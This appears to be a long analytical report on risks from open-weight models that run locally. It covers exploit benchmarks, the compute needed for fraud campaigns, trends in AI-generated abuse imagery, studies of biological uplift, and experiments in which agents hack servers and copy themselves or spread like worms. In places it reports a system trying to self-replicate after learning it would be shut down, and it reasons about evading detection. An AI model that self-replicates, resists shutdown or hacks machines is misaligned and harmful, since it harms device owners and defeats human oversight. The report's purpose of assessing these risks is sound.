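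- Japan's AI Safety Institute found that its ability to write attack code was more than double its predecessor's, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

Memorisation may have inflated some of these scores. Irregular, a company that tests AI security, found that GLM-5.3 kept reproducing memorised code after being told not to, and ExploitBench uses flaws that are already public. But memorisation can't explain all of GLM-5.3's results. Working with Anthropic's researchers, the model also found previously unknown flaws in a browser component and turned them into a working attack.

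Mythos Preview dates from April, so a model that only matched it in August was behind the best closed models. Z.ai itself reports that Mythos 5, Anthropic's June successor, scored 78.0% on ExploitBench. On ExploitGym, a larger set of exploit tasks, Mythos 5 completed 247 and GLM-5.3 completed 130. GLM-5.3 also trails on long attacks. It finished 3 of Irregular's 13 multi-stage scenarios at least once, so at most 23% of its runs succeeded if each scenario had the same number of runs. Epoch AI lists a 29.2% success rate across runs for Mythos Preview on Irregular's scenario benchmark, though the set of scenarios may have differed.

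Even so, the catch-up was fast. In May, Cheng and colleagues expected models at the level of Mythos Preview to become widely available in 6 to 12 months, and GLM-5.3 took about three. It had an unusually large jump to match, as Epoch AI puts Mythos Preview seven months ahead of the previous trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. A large gap in scores therefore doesn't reliably indicate a long lag. In July the best open-weight model completed no exploits on ExploitBench, and a month later a new one succeeded in about one attempt in eight.

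Z.ai did this without building a bigger model. Its model card, *GLM-5.3*, attributes every gain over GLM-5.2 to further training of the same base model, and says that hacking ability "developed faster than we expected". Anyone with the hardware to run GLM-5.2 could switch to GLM-5.3 and get more than twice the exploit ability.

### Why short tasks and long attacks give different lags

AISI's short tasks put GLM-5.2 four months behind and its network almost seven. One reason is the compounding of errors on long tasks. Suppose that all 32 steps are equally hard, that a model gets each one right with probability *p*, and that a run ends at the first failure. Then:

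average steps completed = *p*(1 − *p*³²) ÷ (1 − *p*)

GLM-5.2's average of 11 steps corresponds to getting each step right 92% of the time. Kimi K3's 17 steps correspond to 96%, and the leading closed models' 28.5 steps correspond to 99.3%. These models would score similarly on a test of single steps, but the closed models get more than twice as far as GLM-5.2 on the network.

Real steps vary in difficulty, and the formula can't explain why GLM-5.2 stalled where it did. AISI can't tell whether a stalled model lacks the skill for the next step or has lost track of a long plan. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* favours the second explanation for the gap in general, attributing it less to a lack of basic security knowledge than to trouble staying reliable over long operations. Kimi K3 did well on Irregular's short tasks and became the first open-weight model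 to solve any of the company's multi-stage scenarios, a few months after closed models first did. It solved nothing in the hardest suite, which requires finding new flaws in real software.

The mix of tasks in the short tests also makes the gap look smaller. A person with three years' experience or less could handle 43 of AISI's 70 tasks, and only 8 are at expert level, which is too few to separate strong models. On CyberGym, which asks a model to trigger known flaws but not to exploit them fully, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% and Mythos 5 scored 83.8%. Epoch AI suspects that CyberGym has essentially reached its ceiling, so the similar scores show little about how the two models compare.

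AISI treats its network result as the weaker evidence because it has far fewer networks than short tasks. But an attacker who wants to take over a company has to complete a long sequence of steps, so the longer lag found on the networks is the better guide to that threat. The shorter lag is more useful for judging what a skilled person could get from a model by giving it one problem at a time.

### What fits on a home computer

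The open-weight models behind these results need far more memory than a gaming card has.

| Model | Parameters | Weights at 4 bits | Notable result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 320 billion | 160 GB | Working exploit for known browser flaws |
| GLM-5.3 | 753 billion | 377 GB | 50 complete exploits in 410 attempts |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 1,400 GB | Whole network attack in 1 of 10 runs |

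GLM-5.3-Flash comes closest to running on home computers. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai published its weights too. When Anthropic gave the model public information about two known flaws, it built a working exploit in eight hours, with 20 minutes of human attention and $20.40 in fees. At 4 bits per weight, the model would take the entire memory of five RTX 5090s. Rounding to about 2 bits, as people already do with DeepSeek V4 Flash, would shrink its weights to around 80 GB, small enough for a MacBook Pro with 128 GB of memory. However, Anthropic tested the model through Z.ai's service, and such coarse rounding might well ruin its performance on long, exacting tasks like this one.

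The official results above are only indirect evidence about models that fit on a single gaming card. AISI chose two models that might be the best open-weight models at hacking, which ruled out small ones. Neither its study nor CAISI's reports on GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 give a score for a model with 35 billion parameters or fewer.

General benchmarks can't replace tests of hacking ability, because strong general scores don't always come with strong hacking skills. Kimi K3 scored well in general but was weak at exploit work, and GLM-5.3 more than doubled the exploit ability of a model with the same number of parameters. Qwen3.8-27B's near tie with GLM-5.2 on the Intelligence Index therefore doesn't show that a model on a single gaming card can already do AISI's short tasks about as well as Opus 4.6.

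The one direct claim about small models comes from the startup AISLE, which, according to Epoch AI, says that some small open models can recognise several of the vulnerabilities Anthropic used to demonstrate Mythos Preview. Recognising a flaw is easier than finding it in a large program, and much easier than exploiting it. Still, the claim fits other evidence that the ability to find flaws was already widespread. When Mythos Preview examined curl, which is heavily audited networking software, it found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms, and curl's lead maintainer saw no sign that it did better than earlier tools.

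Models that fit on a gaming card have taken two to five months to match the general ability of large open-weight models. If they catch up in hacking at the same rate, a rough estimate is that local models trail the closed frontier by six to nine months on short tasks and by nine to twelve on long attacks. On that estimate, a model running on a gaming card would match Mythos Preview at writing exploits between October 2026 and January 2027.

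That date could easily be too early. Small models store fewer facts, and exploit work depends on detailed knowledge of particular software. They may also make more errors per step, and those errors compound over a long attack. But distillation could move the date earlier. Filters on closed models may have kept exploit work out of the text that other developers train on, but anyone running GLM-5.3 on their own servers can generate such text without a filter and train a small model on it.

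Slow output would be more of a nuisance than a barrier to a home attacker. Muse Glimmer writes 75 tokens per second on an RTX 5090, so it would take 15 days to write 100 million tokens, AISI's limit for one run on the network. The real time would probably be much shorter, because agents use many of their tokens to re-read earlier work, which is faster than writing.

AISI could replace most of this guesswork by testing a model the size of Qwen3.8-27B on all 70 short tasks. At the prices it reports for DeepSeek V4-Pro, the computing should cost a few tens of dollars.

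## Biological knowledge, fraud and fake media in downloadable models

A single mistake can make a long hacking attack fail, and small models are mostly not reliable enough to carry one out. But a scam email or a cloned voice only has to convince some of the people it reaches, and the models that produce these already run on home computers. Helping someone make biological weapons is much harder, because it requires rare knowledge and someone still has to do the laboratory work. There is little evidence that local models can do this. In the largest laboratory trial so far, even closed frontier models gave novices at most a modest advantage.

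### Four campaigns on a single chip

Puri used a simulation to estimate how much computing power a harmful campaign would need using only models with fewer than 30 billion parameters. The simulation's scale is based on four real cases. In 2015, fraudsters posing as employees cost the networking company Ubiquiti more than $46 million. Around the Brexit referendum, 13,000 automated accounts posted about 65,000 tweets in two weeks. DeepNude, a 2019 program that turned photos of clothed people into fake nudes, had over 95,000 downloads in its first week. The fourth case is voice-cloning fraud, in which a caller imitates someone the victim knows and asks for money.

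Puri split each campaign into pieces of text, images and audio. Running small models such as Mistral 7B and Stable Diffusion XL on an NVIDIA V100, an older data-centre chip, showed how much arithmetic and memory traffic each kind of piece takes. The speed a campaign needs is then:

required speed = total work for all text, image and audio pieces ÷ time available

The inputs, such as the length of the emails and the size of the model needed, are uncertain. Puri therefore used a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats the calculation many times with inputs drawn at random from plausible ranges. The table gives those ranges and the fastest pace they imply.

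| Campaign | Work to generate | Time available | Fastest pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email fraud | 2,500–25,000 emails of 100–500 tokens | 15–30 days | 10 tokens per second |
| Bot network | 50,000–100,000 posts of 50–100 tokens | 15–30 days | 8 tokens per second |
| Fake nudes | 75,000–150,000 images | 50–100 days | One image every 29 seconds |
| Live voice scam | Transcribe 2–10 seconds of speech, write a reply of 10–30 tokens and speak it | 1–2 seconds | 30 tokens per second, plus the audio |

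At the speeds Meta measured for Muse Glimmer, a home computer with an RTX 5090 could write text fast enough for all three campaigns that need it. A good laptop could too, except on the fastest live calls.

Puri compared the required speeds with what a V100 and Apple's M2 Ultra, a desktop chip, can deliver. A single chip could handle a large part of the simulated range for every campaign. Ten V100s, which Puri says cost a few thousand dollars on eBay, would cover even the upper limits. Those limits include a tenfold allowance for work that the simulation leaves out, such as researching victims, so one V100 would be enough without the allowance. Puri ran the models at 16 bits per parameter, and quantizing them to 4 bits would cut the memory traffic for text by nearly three quarters.

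Computing power is therefore not much of an obstacle to these campaigns, but they also need things the simulation leaves out. It assumes the email fraudsters already control company accounts, and it doesn't count the effort of setting up 13,000 social media accounts. For the voice scam, Puri measured an ordinary text-to-speech model and left out any training on the victim's voice. The Ubiquiti and Brexit campaigns happened before language models could write such text. The simulation therefore shows that a home computer could replace the writers, which may or may not make such campaigns more harmful.

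Puri concedes that a more basic assumption of the simulation, that models of this size are good enough, is "not totally proven".

### Whether small models are convincing enough

The assumption looks sound for short persuasive text. Puri cites an experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) in which open models with as few as 7 billion parameters were as politically persuasive as many larger ones and, in Puri's summary, more persuasive than a human control group. At 4 bits each, the weights of a 7-billion-parameter model take up 3.5 GB, so it can run on an ordinary laptop.

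That experiment tested single messages, and size seems to matter more in conversation. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes large studies in which people discussed political issues with a chatbot, and larger models shifted their views more. But extra training for persuasion made more difference than size, and smaller open models that received it could rival larger ones. This training also made the models' claims less accurate, but that is unlikely to deter a fraudster.

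The evidence on phishing is less direct. Puri cites a 2024 experiment by Heiding and colleagues in which Claude 3.5, a closed model, wrote phishing emails as persuasive as those of human experts. Several open models of under 32 billion parameters have since overtaken Claude 3.5 on LM Arena. Arena rankings are based on which answers voters prefer, so they don't test whether people would fall for a phishing email. Still, writing a short, convincing email mostly takes general writing skill, so small models can probably do it too.

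Fake images and audio need even smaller models. StyleGAN2, which generates faces, has under a billion parameters. In one experiment that Puri cites, people recognised its faces as fake only about 60% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. In another, people detected about 60% of fake audio clips from generators such as MelGAN, which has under 10 million parameters. Newer generators are better, and the participants were looking or listening for fakes, which victims of fraud usually aren't.

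### Sexual abuse imagery

Child sexual abuse imagery is the clearest sign that people already use open models to make harmful media. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, identified 8,029 realistic AI-generated images and videos in 2025, 14% more than in 2024 (*‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high*, 2026). The number of videos rose from 13 to 3,443, according to the charity's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)*. In *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%*, Pandey (2026) reports that the charity found 6,310 images in the first half of 2026, 40% more than in all of 2025.

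These counts depend partly on where the charity's analysts look and what the public reports to them. The yearly totals imply that they found about 7,000 still images in 2024 and about 4,600 in 2025, a fall of about a third, before the number rose again. Such swings make the image counts a poor guide to how much people are producing. The rise in videos is too large to dismiss in the same way, and the charity notes that open-source video models became much more widely available in 2025.

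The Internet Watch Foundation's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse* (2026) says that models can be trained on photographs of real abuse. Anyone who did this on a monitored service would risk being caught, so offenders have a strong reason to use models they control. The charity's figures don't show how many of the AI-generated files came from home computers. Legislators have begun to outlaw models that generate abuse images, as well as the images themselves.

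### How dangerous OpenAI could make gpt-oss

The most thorough public test of an open-weight model's biological risks comes from OpenAI. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe trying to make gpt-oss-120B as dangerous as they could before the company released it. They first trained it to stop refusing unsafe requests, which brought refusals close to zero without reducing its general ability. They then trained it on biology tasks, giving it a web browser. They assumed an attacker with technical expertise and at least a million dollars to spend on computing.

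OpenAI wanted to know whether the tuned model would reach "High", its label for a model that could give novices meaningful extra help in creating a known biological threat. It compared the model with three open-weight models and with a version of o3 that didn't refuse requests. OpenAI had rated o3 below High.

| Biology test | Tuned gpt-oss against o3 | Tuned gpt-oss against open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
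| Practical knowledge that is rarely written down | One point better | About equal to Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in laboratory instructions | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1 |
| Long answers about biological threats | Worse | No clear difference from any of the three |
| Troubleshooting unpublished procedures | Worse | Clearly better |
| Average of four tests by the non-profit SecureBio | About equal | 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with a browser |

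The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the tuned model did not reach High. OpenAI published the weights in August 2025.

The company tested its own product, mostly on harmless stand-ins for dangerous tasks. The comparison with other open-weight models probably overstates what gpt-oss added, because the researchers tuned only gpt-oss. With the same tuning, DeepSeek R1 or Kimi K2 might have done as well or better.

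A bigger problem is that the result is out of date. Qwen3.6 27B, which fits on a gaming card, has since far outscored gpt-oss-120B on the Intelligence Index, and OpenAI's conclusion may not apply to it. Wallace and colleagues expected that even small open models might reach High if progress continued. They also warned that a series of releases could get there gradually, with each adding little to the last. OpenAI also released a 20-billion-parameter version, which is far easier to run at home, but did the worst-case tuning only on gpt-oss-120B.

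In a July 2026 government test, CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models it tested, though less often than other Chinese models. CAISI did not check whether the answers were correct. Open-weight models have nearly caught up on general science. CAISI measured 91.4% for GLM-5.2 on GPQA Diamond, compared with 92.9% for Mythos Preview, and Qwen reports a score close to both for Qwen3.8-27B.

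### A laboratory trial with novices

A model's test scores don't show whether a beginner could do the laboratory work with its help. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this directly with 153 people who had little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. The study randomly assigned about half to use the internet alone, while the others could also use the best closed models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI with the safety filters switched off. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked without guidance on five laboratory tasks modelled on the production of a virus.

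The main outcome was completing all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference that could easily be due to chance.

With so few successes, the trial could not have reliably detected a moderate benefit. The researchers had planned for success rates of 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rate they saw, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. They therefore pooled the results from all five tasks in an unplanned analysis, and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. That range includes no effect, but it makes a threefold benefit unlikely. The AI group also got further before failing, with a higher completion rate on 21 of 22 intermediate steps.

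AI helps novices much more when the work stays on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested 57 novices on written and programming problems relevant to biological threats. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, and they beat experts on three of the four tests with expert scores. The UK AI Security Institute also found that AI multiplied non-experts' odds of writing workable laboratory instructions by 4.7.

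The contrast suggests that novices lacked practical skill more than information. In the laboratory trial, both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because handling living cells is easier to learn by watching. Heavier AI users also did no better on the one task where the researchers could test this. The UK institute reports the opposite from its own laboratory studies but gives no success rates. Zhang and colleagues found that the models often scored higher alone than novices did with their help, so the benefit could grow if people got better at using AI, even if the models stayed the same.

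Although the participants used closed models, the trial now gives a rough idea of what a local model might add. One of the models available to them was o3, and by April 2026 Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B had come close to o3's score on the ECI. The trial is less informative about the frontier models of late 2026. Participants also had a fully equipped laboratory and all the materials, which an attacker would have to obtain, and DNA synthesis companies can screen orders.

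### Facts that a small model does not store

OpenAI treated ChatGPT Agent, a closed system from July 2025, as High in biology. If local models matched it at the general lag of 5 to 15 months, they would have reached that level between December 2025 and October 2026. Biology could take longer because small models recall rare facts poorly. Wallace and colleagues point out that many harmful abilities depend more on combining knowledge about the world than on reasoning, so weak recall should matter more in biology than in programming.

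A novice will also struggle to notice when the model gets a fact wrong. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, even the frontier models often recommended the wrong materials for one of the hardest tasks. Participants with AI made their first requests for materials sooner than those without it, but they were no more likely to request the right ones. A small model that gets more details wrong would probably waste even more of a beginner's time.

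Document retrieval can partly make up for this weakness. Software searches the web or a collection of files for relevant passages and adds them to the conversation, so the model can read facts it never stored. In OpenAI's experiment, most of the improvement in biology came from removing refusals and adding the browser. Browsing did little for hacking, where it found useful information only 4% of the time. Retrieval could also undo some of the effect of filtering hazardous text out of a model's training data.

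It is uncertain how much a small model would gain from browsing. OpenAI did not separate the effect of browsing from that of removing refusals, and its model had 117 billion parameters. A smaller one may be worse at judging which sources to trust and at combining them. The UK AI Security Institute found that AI agents with search tools could fetch the right entries from scientific databases when given only general instructions, but still had trouble combining what they found. Some knowledge isn't in any document, and OpenAI's tests include questions that might require contacting the researchers who did the work.

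Searching the web also leaves records with search engines and websites, although searches for scientific papers would rarely look suspicious. Searching a collection of papers stored on the same computer leaves no such records. Retrieval could therefore shorten the delay caused by poor recall without restoring the monitoring that a closed service provides. It would help much less with a beginner's lack of practical skill, which seems to have been the main obstacle in the laboratory trial.

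## Could AI systems spread across ordinary devices

A local model normally stays on the machine where its user put it. If it can hack, it could break into another computer and install a working copy of itself, which could then do the same. Small models have done this in laboratories, but they ran on data-centre chips and attacked machines that researchers had made easy to break into. Cheap household devices can also run a small model, but so slowly that each new installation would take days. Nobody has yet shown a small model copying itself from one such device to another.

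### The steps from one copy to many

In 2024 METR, a non-profit that tests what AI agents can do on their own, described a threat it called rogue replication. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) summarises it as agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown. AISI's *RepliBench*, a set of tests from 2025, lists the abilities such an agent would need: obtaining model weights, running them on new machines, finding the money or computing power to continue, and keeping control of the machines while people try to take them back. Small open-weight models change what each step requires.

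| Step | Large closed model | Small open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Obtain the weights | Steal them from the developer | Download them |
| Obtain machines | Rent or hack data-centre servers | Hack ordinary computers as well |
| Run the model | Coordinate many powerful chips | Use one gaming card, or link several weak devices |
| Pay to continue | Earn or steal the rent for servers | Leave the owners of hacked machines to pay for electricity |
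| Resist shutdown | Hide from a few professional hosting companies | Spread over many owners who rarely check |

Being able to download open weights freely probably matters most, because it removes the need to steal them. AISI found that the best models of early 2025 still struggled to steal weights through realistic defences. A closed model that escaped its developer's control could also install an open-weight model on new machines, although it would then be spreading a different model rather than itself.

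People could release such an agent on purpose, or it could start copying itself unprompted. According to Air and colleagues, AISI has seen no spontaneous attempts in its tests. Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, report spontaneous attempts in staged scenarios where the system discovered that people meant to shut it down. The experts in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* worried more about criminals using agents to automate known hacking techniques. How far the copies spread depends on the same quantities in either case.

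### When copies multiply

Suppose that each working copy makes *b* new installations per day on average, and that a fraction *d* of all copies disappears each day because owners clean, unplug or replace their machines. The number of copies then grows at the rate *b* − *d*, and:

doubling time = ln 2 ÷ (*b* − *d*)

A hypothetical agent with a daily replication rate of *b* = 0.3 and a daily removal rate of *d* = 0.2 would double its number of copies in about seven days. If defenders raise *d* to 0.3, growth stops, and if they raise it further, the population dies out. They must remove copies faster than the copies reproduce, but they don't have to find every copy at once. The population grows only if the average copy survives long enough to install more than one successor.

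The installation rate has parts of its own:

*b* ≈ share of attempts that succeed × 24 ÷ hours per attempt

This assumes that a copy always has another vulnerable machine to attack, so it gives an upper limit. A smaller model fits on more machines and takes less time to transfer, both of which raise *b*, but it also makes more mistakes, which lowers *b*. The effect on *d* is also mixed, because household devices have no professional staff watching them, but people switch them off.

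The formula also shows that an agent doesn't need to be reliable to spread. One that fails two times out of three can still multiply if its attempts are quick and its failures don't lead to its detection.

### Small models that have copied themselves

*RepliBench* tests the parts of replication separately, in 20 families of tasks. In the accompanying paper, Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues report that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model they tested, scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 families, but on the hardest versions of only nine, when it had ten attempts at each task. Models were good at ordering cloud servers and moving cryptocurrency but bad at passing identity checks and setting up installations that would keep running. The researchers concluded that the models posed no credible threat of self-replication at the time. Air and colleagues cite a later AISI finding that measured replication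 ability rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025. But passing every component test would not prove that a model could combine the steps.

Pan and colleagues tested the steps together, except for the hacking. They gave 32 AI systems access to a second machine and asked each to create a running copy of itself there, in ten trials per system. Eleven systems succeeded at least once. The success rate rose from 10% for a model with 14 billion parameters to 70% for one with 123 billion. Because the systems already had access, the experiment mostly tested whether a model could install software without help.

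Air and colleagues at Palisade Research also tested whether an agent could break into the machine it copied itself to. They gave an agent on one server a single instruction to hack another server, copy its own model there and start the copy. The target had one simple planted flaw and no defences. A run counted as a success if the new copy answered requests.

| Model | Successful runs, leaving out refusals |
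|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 29 of 36 (81%) |
| GPT-5.4 | 12 of 36 (33%) |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 16 of 48 (33%) |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 9 of 47 (19%) |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 4 of 31 (13%) |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 0 of 25 |

The Qwen models copied themselves. Claude and GPT have no access to their own weights, so they installed the 122-billion-parameter Qwen model instead. Qwen3.6-27B, which fits on a gaming graphics card, completed the whole task repeatedly, succeeding in 33% of the runs in which it did not refuse. Because there were so few runs, the 95% interval around that figure is wide, from 22% to 47%. Including the 11 runs in which it refused, its success rate was 27%.

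In a separate demonstration, Qwen3.6-27B started on a server in Canada and spread to the United States, Finland and India, exploiting a different flaw each time. The three steps took 2 hours and 41 minutes, or about 54 minutes per copy, with no human help after the first instruction. If one attempt in three succeeds and failures take as long as successes, *b* is about nine a day, so defenders would have to remove the average copy within three hours to stop the growth. Air and colleagues cite a 2024 report by the security firm Mandiant, which found that companies take a median of ten days to detect an intrusion.

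However, each host in this test needed a powerful chip. Qwen3.6-27B ran on an A100, a data-centre chip with 80 GB of memory. Air and colleagues argue that the result is within reach of consumer hardware because a compressed version of the model would fit on an RTX 5090. That is plausible but untested, and it would leave much less memory for a long working session. Running out of room for the session was a common reason why agents failed after breaking in. Suitable targets are also scarce, and the researchers expect the main bottleneck to be finding servers that have the right chips, are reachable from the internet and are easy to hack. A public simulator described in The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves* extrapolates Palisade's success rates to the real world, but those rates come from targets that Palisade had planted and pointed out to the agent.

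A worm can get around some of this scarcity because most of the devices it infects don't need to run any AI. In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) built one around an open-weight model that runs on a single graphics chip. When the worm takes over a machine with such a chip, it installs the model there. When it takes over a weaker device, it uses the device to reach further targets and sends questions back to a machine that can run the model.

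In 15 seven-day trials, the worm ran on an isolated network of 33 Linux, Windows and household-type devices with common flaws planted on them. On average it gained elevated access to 23.1 machines and copied itself to 20.4. Starting from one machine, that works out to a doubling about every day and a half. A slower pace than Palisade's is to be expected, because the worm had to survey the network and find each machine's flaws, whereas Palisade named the server to attack. The design also gives defenders better targets, since cleaning a machine that runs the model leaves the weaker devices that depend on it without instructions until they find another such machine.

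### Running a model on household devices

In October 2025 the newsletter Import AI (2025) described prototype malware that relied on a model running on the victim's computer, and noted that most computers had neither a model nor a chip able to run one. Anthropic has since tested much weaker hardware. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Zhou and Freeman (2026) suggest that small models may be months away from spreading across devices such as smart ovens and unbranded TV boxes.

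The evidence comes from separate experiments. In one, Qwen3.5-9B got a model running on eight of nine types of hardware. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers*, these included Macs, a PC with an RTX 4090 and small developer boards, but also Google and AMD chips made for data centres. The result shows that a small model can adapt to unfamiliar machines, which ordinary malware can't do. It is weaker evidence on whether household gadgets make adequate hosts.

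Researchers bought 15 Android TV boxes with 4 GB of memory each, for about $55 apiece, linked them and ran Gemma4-26B-A4B across all of them. The boxes produced a total of 0.39 tokens per second, or about 34,000 a day. An RTX 5090 runs Muse Glimmer, which has slightly more parameters, about 190 times as fast. The boxes would take more than eight years to generate the 100 million tokens that AISI allows for one attempt at its simulated company network. But they could generate between 70 and 340 scam emails a day at the lengths Puri assumed.

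Anthropic estimates that an agent running at this speed would need 71 to 150 hours to set up the Gemma model on a new host, and 28 to 51 hours for the 9-billion-parameter Qwen. For Gemma, that works out to 100,000 to 210,000 tokens of output per installation. A gaming card generating 75 tokens per second would finish in 22 to 47 minutes, close to what Palisade measured, so the delay comes from the boxes' slow hardware rather than from the task.

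Given these times, *b* for the Gemma model is at most 0.16 to 0.34 a day. If owners of TV boxes noticed an infection as quickly as Mandiant's companies do and then removed it, *d* would be about 0.07 a day, and the number of copies would double every three to eight days. This estimate fits the "doubling time of days" that Zhou and Freeman expect, but it assumes that every attempt succeeds. If only one in three does, the number of copies could do anything from doubling every 16 days to slowly declining.

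A model split across several boxes stops running when any one of them drops out, because each holds a different slice of the model. The average speed doesn't reflect this weakness. If each box has a 5% chance of going offline on a given day, a group of 15 has less than an even chance of getting through the day. Spare boxes would help, but each copy of the model would then need more than 15. Few homes have even 15 TV boxes, so most groups would have to work across the internet, where the delays between boxes are longer than on Anthropic's local network.

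The last experiment tested the whole cycle of finding a device, copying files to it, starting a model and repeating the process. Anthropic set up eight simulated Android devices without password protection in Google's cloud. GLM-5.2 reached all eight in four of five trials and seven in the other. No other open-weight model in the test completed the cycle unless GLM-5.2 directed it.

GLM-5.2 was far too large for the simulated devices, so it ran on a separate server and installed Llama 3.1 8B, a much weaker model, on each of them instead of copying itself. One copy of GLM-5.2 would need more than 400 TV boxes at the number of parameters per box used in the Gemma experiment. Anthropic has therefore shown that small models can run on weak devices and that a very large model can direct the spread, but it hasn't shown a small model doing both.

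### Slow output, visible traffic, patches and money

Tom's Hardware considers the threat impractical for now, mainly because the AI would spread slowly. A conventional worm can infect tens of thousands of machines in minutes. At 28 hours per device, the outlet calculates, infecting two million devices would take around 6,300 agent-years. But that figure is the combined working time of all the copies, which would run simultaneously. Growing from one device to two million takes 21 doublings. At 28 hours each, these would take less than four weeks if every device hosted a copy and none failed or disappeared. At the seven-day doubling time in the hypothetical case, they would take about five months.

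Agents could also avoid repeating slow work by using notes from earlier attempts. Scripps News' *AI could soon spread through cheap smart devices, Anthropic warns* describes a test in which copies inherited such notes, and the success rate rose from 45% in the first generation to as much as 84% in later ones. Tom's Hardware suggests a hybrid worm that uses ordinary code for routine work and consults a model only when it meets something unfamiliar. A hybrid would spread much faster than Anthropic's estimates and would be closer to existing malware. The Kimwolf botnet, a network of hacked devices under one operator's control, infected more than two million devices, mostly unbranded TV boxes.

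Network traffic should make a replicating model easier to notice than ordinary malware. Anthropic proposes that internet providers watch for downloads of several gigabytes to devices that have no reason to receive them. This would work better for a smart oven than for a TV box, which receives gigabytes of video on a normal evening, or a gaming PC, which may download games larger than the model. Air and colleagues point out that large transfers are routine on AI servers too. Providers would have to look at where the data came from and at unusual traffic between devices. An agent could try to avoid detection by spreading more slowly, and TechRadar's *AI model ‘self-replication’ is only months away, Anthropic says* describes this trade-off between stealth and speed as an advantage for defenders. In the growth condition, hiding lowers *d* but also lowers *b*.

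Patching stops a conventional worm because the worm carries a fixed list of flaws. The worm that Guan and colleagues built works out a new attack for each machine. It read published warnings to exploit three flaws that became public after its model's training had ended. Patching one flaw would not stop such a worm, although every patch still removes some targets. Many household devices never get patches. Bruce Schneier, a security expert at the Harvard Kennedy School, told Scripps News that the only way to patch a home router is to throw it away and buy a new one. Secure factory settings help more with such devices, and the United Kingdom already bans default passwords.

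An agent might also be able to support itself without a bank account. In AISI's tests, models could persuade simulated people to give them money, but they failed completely at the identity check needed to open an account. However, an agent on hacked machines would have few expenses, and TechRadar reports that Anthropic thinks it might also support itself by selling its work on freelancing sites or using stolen accounts at commercial AI services.

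Selling the work of AI run on hacked TV boxes would earn very little. Anthropic estimates that a fleet the size of Kimwolf, about two million boxes, could run about 133,000 copies of the Gemma model, with the combined output of roughly 40 H100s, a type of data-centre chip. Air and colleagues put the rent for two H100s at $5 to $8 an hour, so the fleet's computing power would be worth $100 to $160 an hour, or less than a fifth of a cent per box per day. A criminal who wanted to run AI would do better to rent the chips. The boxes make sense as hosts only for someone who cares more about being hard to shut down than about output, or for an agent that can't run anywhere else.

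Schneier disagrees that such a system would be unstoppable. "Turn the power off and it goes away," he says, and he thinks that making device makers and internet providers responsible for stopping it lets AI companies avoid responsibility. He is right that turning off the power works on any single device. To stop the spread across a large population, enough owners have to discover that their devices are infected and act to push *d* above *b*. This doesn't have to happen quickly on slow devices, because copies that need 71 to 150 hours per installation can't grow in number if they last less than three days on average. On machines with good graphics chips, owners would have to act within hours.

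### Whether small models will be ready by the end of 2026

Zhou and Freeman write that models with up to 30 billion parameters can already do many of the steps but make mistakes when combining them. They expect small models to match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if these models keep improving at their historical rate on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

This forecast is reasonable for general ability, and perhaps even late. Small models have matched large open-weight ones within two to five months. At that pace, a small model would match GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, between August and November.

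But general scores predict hacking ability poorly, and replication is a long task in which one bad step can ruin an installation, so small models could need a few months more than the index suggests. Palisade's result, however, suggests they could need less time. Qwen3.6-27B, released in April, has already hacked a server and copied itself there. A success rate of one in three can sustain growth on fast machines, so a model can spread without matching GLM-5.2's reliability.

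The projected date also applies to a model that still needs 15 TV boxes. To fit on one box with 4 GB of memory, the model would have to shrink from 30 billion parameters to around 4 billion. At Puri's rate of a tenfold reduction per year, that would take ten or eleven months, which moves the date to late 2027. Gaming PCs could host a capable replicator about a year earlier, but there are fewer of them, and their owners are more likely to notice something else using the graphics card.

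## What developers can no longer do once a model runs offline

Once a model runs on its user's own machine, the only safeguards left are the ones its developer built into the weights. Trained refusals, the most common kind, are easy to remove. Leaving hazardous text out of the training data gives longer-lasting protection, but the main demonstration so far used fairly weak models and covered only biology.

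### Safeguards that run on the server

In 2026 Anthropic disclosed that people had used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development". CBS News attributes the discovery partly to Claude running on a closed system that Anthropic oversees. A developer has to read requests and connect those from the same account to notice such misuse, since a single question about biology usually looks like schoolwork or research. A local model sends no requests to anyone, and any record of the conversation stays on the user's disk.

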